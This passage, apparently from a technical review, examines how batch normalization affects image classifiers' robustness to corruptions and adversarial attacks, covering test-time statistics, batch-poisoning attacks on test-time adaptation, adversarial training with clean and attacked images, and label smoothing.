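| ImageNet-C, VGG19 | 32 | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet20 | 32 | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet18 | 32 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet | 32 | 53.0 | 65.3 |

Schneider and colleagues found improvements in all 25 ImageNet networks they took from the torchvision library. The method also helped networks already trained to resist corruptions. Among these, the best ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 58.1% to 64.5%.

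A few images are enough. With only the new statistics, ResNet50 needed about 8 images to beat the running statistics, and the improvement levelled off after 16 to 32. For smaller samples, Schneider and colleagues mix the two sets of statistics:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{run}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ sets how much weight the running statistics get. With $N = 16$ and a single image, 94% of the mean comes from training. Even this lowered the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, from 76.7% to 71.4%. Using all the images lowered it to 62.2%.

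Benz and colleagues also made a comparison with clean images, which the adversarial experiment lacks. In one layer of a ResNet50, two clean batches of different photographs had very similar statistics. The difference between clean and noisy batches was larger. Schneider and colleagues found that the further the statistics of corrupted images were from those of clean images, the more mistakes the network tended to make.

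Re-estimation can also do harm. Benz and colleagues compared a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10-C with networks of the same design that had trained on each corruption, all at medium severity:

| Corruption | Running statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
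| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

For brightness, the original network was already within about a point of the network trained on that corruption, so new statistics could help little, and estimating them from only 32 images introduced errors. Performance improved most on noisy images. Noise is also the only kind of damage to CIFAR-10 images that consistently hurt networks with BN more than unnormalized ones, so mismatched statistics are a good candidate for the cause of that extra harm.

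The variance seems to matter more than the mean on CIFAR-10-C. Replacing only the variance raised this network's average accuracy from 68.2% to 79.3%, a larger gain than replacing both. This is plausible because noise adds variance to a channel. But on ImageNet-C, replacing either one alone lowered the accuracy of a ResNet50, while replacing both raised it.

Re-estimating the statistics helps less with other kinds of change in the images. When Schneider and colleagues mixed different corruptions in the same batch, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one pair of statistics cannot fit them all. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, the error stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings, it fell by only 2 points. A large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did slightly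 worse with re-estimated statistics.

These failures worried a reviewer whose comments the conference NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper. The reviewer suspected that the method mainly fixed a peculiarity of ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues responded with results on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions, where the method reduced the error from 63.8% to 59.9%. The reviewer raised the score but still doubted that such shifts were the most common or important in practice. Another reviewer pointed out that correcting the mean and variance does not rule out other changes in the activations.

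### Is batch normalization responsible for the mismatch?

Schneider and colleagues argue that BN itself is not why networks fail on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, ResNet50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% with BN, 72.4% with group normalization and 72.0% with Fixup initialization, but the network with BN did far better than the other two once its stored statistics were replaced. On this view, corruption shifts the activations in all these networks. The weights and biases of a network without BN have also been fitted to clean images, but computing a few averages is not enough to correct them.

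At test time, the running statistics are constants that one can fold into the preceding convolution. A network without batch normalization, which has learned ordinary biases from clean images, can therefore suffer the same mismatch under attack. This weakens the mismatch account of adversarial vulnerability. To show why batch normalization makes things worse, one would have to explain why the stored statistics are more fragile than those biases. One possible reason is that a small running variance gives the layer a large multiplier, but that explanation is the same as the amplification account.

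Layer, group and instance normalization are a harder test for this view because they store no statistics, yet Benz and colleagues found that they also lowered robustness. Awais and colleagues' results are more favourable to their hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, their network with layer normalization kept 30.1% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the unnormalized network and 6 percentage points more than the one with BN. But the unnormalized network had trained poorly, so it is a weak baseline. Awais and colleagues also write that the alternatives always beat BN under attack, but under Carlini and Wagner's attack their Fixup network reached 17.9% and their network with BN reached 23.7%.

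Stored statistics probably contribute little, if anything, to adversarial vulnerability. In Benz and colleagues' tests, layer normalization and BN differed by only 2 points on average, and instance normalization did worse than either. It remains possible that normalization does harm in several ways and that stored statistics add to the harm in BN alone. For corruptions, replacing the stored statistics recovers 10 points or more on many networks, because a corruption shifts a whole batch of images in a similar way.

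### When one image's prediction depends on the rest of the batch

Using statistics from the test batch creates a new weakness because replacing one image can change the output for another, as in the four-activation example at the start. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an attack. The attacker targets someone else's image without altering it. They use PGD to alter their own images in the same batch until the shared statistics cause the model to assign the target image to a wrong class of the attacker's choice.

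In batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, 5 malicious images succeeded 81% of the time and 10 succeeded 99% of the time. The attack needed more malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, where 10 succeeded 26% of the time and 40 succeeded 93% of the time. The attacker can also aim to raise the error across the other images in the batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 48% to 79%.

The malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, so a person might notice them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8 levels, attacks with 32 malicious images still succeeded almost every time. But the attacker knew the network's weights and could read all the other images in the batch, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

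Mixing in the running statistics reduces the risk, because an attacker cannot change them at test time. When Wu and colleagues gave them 60% of the weight in an adversarially trained network, the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images fell to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. They warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed. *MedBN* (2024) proposes another defence and identifies the same problem, which is that the network adapts to the test images, some of which may be malicious, before classifying them.

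Researchers still treated the risk as unresolved in 2025 and 2026. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends it to federated systems, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, remove the attacker's need to see other people's images. The attacker needs only a copy of the original model, which may be public, and some images of their own to submit. They practice on random groups of those images, using some in place of the victims' images, and adjust the perturbations until they work across many groups.

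The attack affects only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch, and succeeds about 90% of the time. Other predictions stay close to normal, so an operator without the correct labels would have trouble noticing the attack. The attacker's images must still share a batch with the victim's. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack targets services that update their weights as well as their statistics, so BN is not the only route for an attack.

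Running statistics avoid this weakness, as does the single-image version of Schneider and colleagues' method, because no other user's image can affect the result. The single-image version loses nearly two thirds of the improvement that full re-estimation gives on ImageNet-C.

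## Batch normalization in adversarial training

Almost all the networks that BN made easier to attack had trained on clean images. In adversarial training that uses only attacked images, BN tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy. Problems arise when training mixes clean and attacked images, and researchers disagree about whether BN's statistics cause them.

### Training on attacked images alone

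In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks only on PGD images, with and without BN. They used an 18-layer ResNet and a plain network with five convolutional layers, and tested both with AutoAttack.

| Network | Budget (levels of 255) | Clean: without → with BN | AutoAttack: without → with BN |
|---|---|---|---|
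| Plain | 8 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 34.5 → 39.4 |
| Plain | 10 | 55.8 → 69.1 | 28.5 → 33.6 |
| Plain | 16 | 38.9 → 54.2 | 16.9 → 22.5 |
| ResNet18 | 16 | 55.8 → 66.4 | 21.3 → 24.3 |

BN raised both figures in every row. These budgets are far larger than the 1 to 4 levels at which BN lowered robustness after standard training.

Sridhar and colleagues attribute the improvement to more stable training. At large budgets, adversarial training produces large gradients and oversized updates, and a network can collapse into giving every image the same label. With BN, the gradients were much smaller and the loss curved much less sharply. On MNIST, their unnormalized network collapsed at the largest training budget, while the same network with BN trained normally and kept 94.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, the second-best result on the attack's public leaderboard at the time.

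So BN seems to help a network learn whatever lowers its training loss. In standard training that includes non-robust features, but these stop being useful on attacked images. In the two-feature problem that illustrated tilting, the best linear classifier under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.2 gives the small feature about a quarter of the large one's weight, whereas standard training on normalized features gave it 20 times the large one's weight. Rescaling the features changes how fast training approaches the best classifier under attack, but doesn't change which classifier is best.

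This fits the finding by Benz and colleagues that LIGS stays close to 1 under adversarial training, which leaves BN little room to lower it. LIGS is a limited measure, so the robust accuracies are better evidence.

Adding BN layers does not undo the benefit of adversarial training either. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2020) trained residual networks on attacked ImageNet images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. If BN layers inevitably amplified perturbations, the deeper networks, which have more of them, should have done worse. Adversarial training may find weights that offset the amplification, and skip connections may limit it.

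### Adding clean images to the mix

Xie and Yuille found a different problem when they followed Goodfellow and colleagues' older recipe of training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a budget of 16 levels. Their attack was targeted, meaning it tried to make the network choose a specific wrong class, picked at random. They kept all the attacked images in each mini-batch and removed a growing share of the clean ones.

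| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Removing every clean image from the training data raised accuracy under the long attack by 18.3 points. Under the short attack, however, the network trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images was more accurate by nearly 4 points. A network trained on such a mix can apparently learn to defeat short attacks without becoming robust.

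Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, or domains. A BN layer that receives both estimates one mean and one variance for the mixture, and these fit neither kind well. To test this, they gave the network two sets of BN layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights.

Separate BN layers for clean and attacked images restored robustness. With the layers for attacked images in use at test time, the network kept 38.3% accuracy under the long attack, almost as much as when it was trained without clean images. With the layers for clean images, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network with standard training (78.9%). Replacing BN with group normalization, which avoids mixing clean and attacked images, also restored robustness, to 39.0%. The running statistics of the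 two sets of BN layers differed visibly in a sample of 20 channels, with larger means and variances for attacked images.

However, someone has to choose which batch normalization layers to use at test time without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The layers for attacked images classified only 64.4% of clean images correctly. The network with group normalization classified 67.5% correctly and doesn't require this choice.

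Xie and Yuille also found that using running statistics only at test time can reduce robustness even in a network trained without clean images, though by far less than mixing in clean images did. In some channels, the variance of a mini-batch still differed from the running variance late in training. Training with the running statistics for the last 10 epochs raised accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2%.

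### Separate statistics or separate parameters?

A second set of BN layers gives attacked images their own mean and variance, as well as their own learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) separated the two effects in a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The network lost nearly all its robustness by the end of mixed training when it used one shared set of BN layers. With shared statistics but separate scales and shifts, it matched a network with fully separate BN layers, at over 34% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 4 levels.

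In networks with layer or group normalization, shared scales and shifts also left almost no robustness. This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalization. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attack, which was stronger because any wrong class counted as a success. If they are right, mixed training can fail without BN, so corrupted batch statistics cannot fully explain why it fails.

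Zhang and colleagues ran the fuller comparison on CIFAR-10, which also tested separate statistics with a shared scale and shift. They trained a ResNet18 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Where the network kept separate statistics or a separate scale and shift for the two kinds of image, the table shows results using those for attacked images.

| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean, budget 8 | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Clean, budget 16 | AutoAttack, budget 16 |
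|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Statistics | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| Scale and shift | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Both | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |

At 8 levels, separating either the statistics or the scales and shifts restored most of the robustness. At 16 levels, separating the scales and shifts restored all of it, while separating the statistics restored less than half. The statistics therefore matter, but less than Xie and Yuille thought.

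The top row also weakens one of Xie and Yuille's arguments. They observed that mixed training did not harm robustness at 8 levels, or on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and suggested that the two distributions are closer in those cases. Yet the mixed network of Zhang and colleagues kept only 7.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. It kept 49.8% under a weaker attack, ten-step PGD, so that test alone would have missed the failure.

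In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics during training, normalizing attacked images with the statistics of clean images and clean images with those of attacked ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed within a point of the result for ordinary separate layers. If the two kinds of image had needed very different statistics, the swap should have lowered accuracy substantially.

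Zhang and colleagues also explain why Xie and Yuille's plot showed such different statistics. The two sets of BN layers had learned different scales and shifts, so even the same image would produce different activations in later layers. When they recomputed both sets of statistics with the same scales and shifts, the values were very close. A similar plot in a later paper by Wang and colleagues has the same problem to a greater degree, because it compares two separately trained networks.

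The statistics must fit the learned parameters. At 8 levels, the layers for attacked images kept 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their statistics with those stored in the layers for clean images, accuracy fell to 9.2%. When they recomputed the statistics by passing clean images through the layers for attacked images, accuracy was 46.6%. Whether the statistics came from clean or attacked images made little difference, as long as they were computed with the same parameters.

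Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks competing for the same weights. In support, they kept one set of BN layers but gave the network two final classification layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16 levels rose from 0.5% to 16.5%. They also tried penalizing the network for giving different outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. A network with one set of BN layers and this penalty was about as robust as one with separate BN layers, and its clean accuracy was 7 points higher.

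The penalty does not work well in every setting. Xie and Yuille had tried a similar one on ImageNet, and it raised accuracy under the long attack only from 20.9% to 23.0%. The two-task view also does not explain which weights the tasks compete for, or why separating so few of them helps so much. But it accounts for more of the results than the two-distribution hypothesis does, because it also covers the networks with layer and group normalization.

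### Using attacked images to raise clean accuracy

Separate BN layers are also useful when robustness is not the goal. AdvProp, a method from 2019, trains on clean and attacked images with separate BN layers, then uses only the layers for clean images. Rebuffi and colleagues describe the attacked images as a regularizer that improves accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Xie and Yuille saw a small gain of this kind, 0.4 points, with their clean layers.

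A network can handle clean and attacked images differently without BN. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses layer normalization. They used the same parameters for clean and attacked images except for one learned input vector, the classification token, which holds 768 of the network's 86 million parameters. With the clean token, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.6%, 0.9 points higher than after standard training. With the other token, accuracy was 49.9% under a 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels.

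The clean BN layers improve clean accuracy but provide no robustness. With these layers, the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues classified 94.9% of clean images correctly but only 0.1% under AutoAttack at 8 levels. The network thus behaves like two different networks depending on which set of BN layers it uses, even though both sets share every convolution.

### Training without batch normalization

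Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, accepted the two-distribution hypothesis and removed BN altogether. They trained ImageNet networks on equal parts clean and attacked images, with an attack budget of 8 levels, and called the method NoFrost, for normalizer-free robust training. The table gives percentages for ResNet50.

| Training | Normalization | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
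|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | BN | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Standard | None | 75.02 | 0.00 | |
| Mixed | BN | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | None | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

Compared with the standard BN network, the normalizer-free network lost only 2.00 points of clean accuracy, while mixed training with BN lost 16.78. The normalizer-free network was also more robust, by 9 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack, which was run in a faster version with two of the usual attacks. Removing BN did not by itself improve robustness. After standard training, both networks failed almost completely, because a perturbation of 8 levels is well above the budgets that unnormalized networks can withstand.

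To keep the network trainable without BN, Wang and colleagues used an existing design that normalizes weights instead of activations. For filter $i$ with $N$ weights, whose mean is $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the network uses

$$\hat W_{ij}=g\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N},$$

where $g$ is a fixed number. If a filter has weights of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and $g$ is 1, the network uses −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80 instead. The new weights always add up to zero and have a Euclidean length of $g$. This keeps activations from drifting as they pass through the layers, but the calculation never looks at the images. Unlike BN, it does not enlarge a channel because its activations happen to vary little, so the tilting account would also predict a benefit.

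Apart from the architecture, both networks had the same main settings: 90 epochs, ten PGD steps per attack, and the same learning rate schedule, batch size and weight decay. The weak point is the baseline, a BN network trained on mixed images, which is the setting that suits BN worst. Wang and colleagues do not compare their method at 8 levels with a BN network trained only on PGD images.

In a comparison using a 26-layer ResNet, a normalizer-free network reached 70.1% clean accuracy and 6.3% accuracy under a self-tuning version of PGD. The alternative used two separate sets of BN layers and blended their outputs in different proportions. A blend with similar robustness had only 57.1% clean accuracy.

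Instance normalization also avoids mixed statistics, so it can be used to test this explanation. In the same 26-layer network, replacing BN with instance normalization raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8%, while removing normalization raised it to 70.1%. If mixed statistics were BN's only fault, instance normalization should have brought accuracy closer to 70.1%. The test is rough because instance normalization also lowers accuracy in ordinary ImageNet training, as Wu and He found.

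Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing BN in this way weakens robustness against stronger attacks. Xie and Yuille's results lend this some support, since their mixed network lost most of its apparent robustness when the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 2,000. Wang and colleagues report some evidence against it. At a budget of 4 levels, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowered their network's accuracy only from 36.1% to 36.0%.

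The accuracy lost through mixed training with BN also varies widely between studies. Each pair of figures in the next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent. The attack is 2,000-step PGD for Xie and Yuille and AutoAttack for the others.

| Study | Dataset and network | Budget | One set of BN layers | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Yuille | ImageNet, ResNet152 | 16 | 78.0 / 20.9 | Group normalization: 67.5 / 39.0 |
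| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 16 | 93.7 / 0.5 | Separate BN layers: 61.8 / 23.1 |
| Sridhar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 16 | 51.3 / 12.5 | No normalization: 81.1 / 16.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 8 | 59.3 / 6.2 | No normalization: 74.1 / 9.4 |

The BN network stayed accurate on clean images but lost robustness in the upper two rows, and it lost much of its clean accuracy in the lower two. The clean accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks differ by 42 points, even though the networks had similar architectures and the same budget.

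One possible reason is that clean and attacked images may have passed through the BN layers in separate batches. Each kind would then have its own statistics during training, but both would share the running statistics at test time. Zhang and colleagues' network with separate statistics and a shared scale and shift had 55.9% clean accuracy and 10.6% under AutoAttack when it used the statistics of attacked images, close to the result of Sridhar and colleagues. If so, part of the damage in the lower rows comes from an implementation detail.

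Removing normalization improved mixed training in both studies that tried it. But Sridhar and colleagues got their most robust ResNet18, with 24.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, by keeping BN and leaving out the clean images. Their mixed-trained network without BN was 15 points more accurate on clean images but 8 points less robust. The better choice depends on how much clean accuracy a user will give up.

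### Adversarial training of the BN layers alone

BN layers hold very few of a network's weights, so training them alone shows how much robustness a network can gain by rescaling the features it already has. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* ("fragile" means non-robust), Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took a ResNet20 trained normally on CIFAR-10, froze its filters and adversarially trained only the BN layers, which hold 0.15% of the parameters. For comparison, they did the same with filters left at their random starting weights. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8 levels on 1,000 test images.

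| Adversarially trained part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| BN statistics | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| BN scale and shift | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| BN statistics, scale and shift | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| BN layers on random filters | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| Whole network, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Updating the running statistics with attacked images did not help, which is further evidence that mismatched stored statistics do not cause most of the vulnerability. Changing the scale and shift while holding the statistics fixed severely reduced accuracy on clean images, probably because the stored statistics no longer matched the activations coming from the altered earlier layers.

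Changing both gave the network 29.5% robust accuracy, about 70% of what full adversarial training achieved. Random filters gave almost no robust accuracy, so the filters from standard training must carry information useful for robust classification. This casts further doubt on the claim by Benz and colleagues that networks with BN forget most of their robust features. But retraining every BN layer can also combine old filters into new features, so the experiment does not prove that the robust features existed before retraining.

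Walter and colleagues think the BN layers switch off some of the fragile features. They cite an average drop of 0.177 in the BN multipliers. This is only weak support, because multipliers can be negative. Changing one from 1 to −1 lowers the average but leaves the channel just as strong. The distribution of absolute values would be a better test.

Xie and Yuille had tried something similar on ImageNet, fine-tuning the BN layers of a standard network on attacked images, but its accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%. Their perturbation budget was twice as large and the dataset much harder, which may explain the difference. When they instead took a network trained only on attacked images and fine-tuned its BN layers on clean ones, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. Filters from adversarial training thus adapt to clean images more easily than filters from standard training adapt to attacks.

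Noam Zeise and Vlaar (2025) use partial adversarial training, in which only some parts of a network learn from attacked images, to study how robustness depends on the optimization of BN layers and on other design choices. Vlaar cites as motives the earlier finding that different layers contribute differently to robustness and the surprising amount that BN layers can achieve on their own. The paper's title describes the layers as having an "outsized effect" on robustness, but the abstract does not give the size or direction of that effect.

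### Normalization in robust networks

Robust networks do not require any single type of normalization. Rebuffi and colleagues reported in 2022 that their adversarially trained vision transformer, which uses layer normalization, was the most robust then known on ImageNet at 4 levels. BN remains common in convolutional networks, often with separate layers for clean and attacked images. *SOLAR* (2025), a method for training networks of many sizes at once, still uses separate layers and justifies them by a mismatch between the distributions of clean and attacked images, despite the evidence that separate scales and shifts matter more.

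High robust accuracy in networks with BN shows that BN is compatible with robustness, but not that it helps. The vision transformer's success does not show that layer normalization is better either, because the model differs from a ResNet in far more than its normalization. Comparisons between networks that differ only in normalization are more informative, and those by Sridhar and colleagues favour BN when all the training images are attacked.

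## Regularizers that raise clean accuracy while changing the features learned

A regularizer is any change to training that is meant to help a network do better on new images, not just on its training set. BN acts partly as one. Developers usually choose among regularizers by clean accuracy, which Galloway and colleagues consider too narrow a test. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested reducing other regularization when BN is used, since this does not lower clean accuracy. Galloway and colleagues argue that it may still lower robustness, which depends on how each regularizer works.

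### Equal accuracy from different features

Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, however fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show where this leads in a model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

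When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature $x_1$ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$ with the same budget, because $x_1$ is always +1 or −1.

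Suppose one regularizer produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, and another produces one that averages 3,007 of the weak features. Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 95%.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | With random noise (standard deviation 0.5) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| 3,007 weak features | 95% | 93% | 5% |
| All 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.1% |

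The first two classifiers have about the same accuracy on both clean and noisy inputs, and a developer who looked only at those columns would choose the third.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model the conflict is unavoidable at high accuracy. If a classifier's clean error is $\delta$, its accuracy under an attack with a budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

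or $19\delta$ when $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can keep at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% can keep at most 19%. To get above 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to trust the weak features in some cases where the strong one is wrong. But an attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and make it look like an input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as the others, which explains the factor of 19.

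The model assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues note that people may be an exception on real images, though a network could still rely on fragile features even where a better classifier exists. They found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training on only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

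The same regularizer can raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on the number of training images. In one set of experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more.

The model does not explain why BN in particular would favour weak features. Every feature in it already has a variance of about 1, so normalizing the features changes almost nothing. Even without BN, logistic regression that starts from zero weights relies mainly on the weak features after a single step. Rescaling mattered in the two-feature example used to illustrate tilting because the fragile feature there was also small in scale.

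### Which margin does batch normalization widen?

Two theoretical results seem to imply that BN should make classifiers more robust, because both connect BN with margins. A margin is how far a training example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the two results use different units for it.

Cao and colleagues analyze a linear classifier with BN on its output. They assume that some weight vector $w$ gives $y_i\,w^\top x_i = 1$ for every training example, which is usually possible when there are at least as many input dimensions as examples. Training uses the whole dataset at every step, with small initial weights and a small learning rate. For data with a mean of zero, they define the margin of example $i$ as

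$$m_i=\frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w^\top x_j)^2}},$$

and prove that the margins of all $n$ training examples become equal. The theorem does not state that the margins become wide in pixels. The denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's own scores, so once the margins are equal, each of them is exactly 1, however close the images are to the boundary.

In a two-pixel example, one class contains the images $(1, 0.1)$ and $(3, 0.1)$, and the other contains $(-1, -0.1)$ and $(-3, -0.1)$. The uniform-margin classifier uses only the second pixel, because only that pixel has the same value throughout a class. In the normalized units of Cao and colleagues, all its margins are 1, but every image is 0.1 from the boundary in pixel space. The maximum-margin classifier, which training without BN approaches, has weights proportional to $(1, 0.1)$. Its smallest normalized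 margin is only 0.45, but the nearest image is 1.0 from the boundary. BN therefore more than doubles the smallest normalized margin while reducing the nearest image's distance from the boundary to a tenth.

The maximum-margin classifier has, by definition, the greatest possible L2 distance in pixel space to the nearest training image, so the uniform-margin classifier's distance can never be greater. But the uniform-margin classifier can have higher clean accuracy. Cao and colleagues extend their theorem to a linear convolutional network with one filter and apply it to images made of several patches. Each patch contains the same faint signal, positive for one class and negative for the other, under much stronger noise. The uniform-margin classifier makes no errors on new images, while the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a fixed share.

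With four patches of 100 pixels each and noise of standard deviation 1, Cao and colleagues' conditions require the signal in a patch to have a length of at most 0.0025. A perturbation of total length 0.005 is therefore enough to bring any image to the uniform-margin boundary, although the noise already in the image has a length of about 20. BN does generalize better in this example, as Cao and colleagues say, but its perfect clean accuracy depends on an extremely fragile feature.

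The second result, from *Batch Normalization Explained*, concerns the noise in BN's batch statistics. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that, for independent layer inputs with a mean of zero, the variance of the batch mean is inversely proportional to the batch size. The decision boundary therefore shifts a little from one batch to the next during training. They argue that a network can classify its training images reliably despite these shifts only if the boundary stays some distance from the images, which widens the margin.

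Balestriero and Baraniuk's proof covers the size of the noise but not the width of the margin. To support the claim that noise widens the margin, they added further noise to a nine-layer ResNet, which increased the variance of the batch statistics by about 15%. Clean accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10, from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.16% to 96.41% on SVHN. A wider margin is only one possible reason for these gains. The experiment also compares BN with noisier BN, so it cannot show that BN gives a wider margin than no normalization would. They themselves prove that, before training, BN places the decision boundary through the data in every mini-batch.

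Even if jitter does widen the margin, it does so in proportion to each channel's standard deviation. In a batch of 128 independent activations, the batch mean varies by about 0.09 of that standard deviation. In the two-feature example, this is equivalent to shifting the large feature by 0.125 in the input, but the small one by only 0.006. Tolerating the jitter therefore gives a network hardly any protection against an attacker who can move the small feature by 0.2. Jitter could still help somewhat, which would fit Galloway and colleagues' finding that smaller batches gave more robust networks at moderate depths.

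Even when distance is measured in input units, the comparison between classifiers depends on the norm. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the mean of a class is 3 units in L2 from the boundary of the classifier that averages all 10,000 weak features, and 0.9 units from the boundary of the strong-feature classifier. In L-infinity, the distances are 0.03 and 0.9. A regularizer that maximized L2 distance would therefore favor the averaging classifier, which fails under the L-infinity attack.

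### Label smoothing and weak attacks

Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the network. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. This discourages the network from making extremely confident predictions. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing improved clean accuracy and robustness to several attacks.

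*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested the robustness of label-smoothed networks more severely. A WideResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9, which sets the target to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. Its clean accuracy was 94.7%, slightly below the 95.4% of standard training. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of an adversarially trained network at an L-infinity budget of 8 pixel levels.

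| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| Self-tuning PGD | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| PGD from 20 specially chosen starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |
| PGD perturbations from a standard network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

The fourth row casts doubt on label smoothing as a defence, despite its large advantage in the earlier rows over a standard network of the same design, which had 0% accuracy under PGD. The earlier rows also give reason for doubt, because doubling the number of PGD steps raised accuracy by 11 points, when a longer attack should do at least as much damage as a shorter one.

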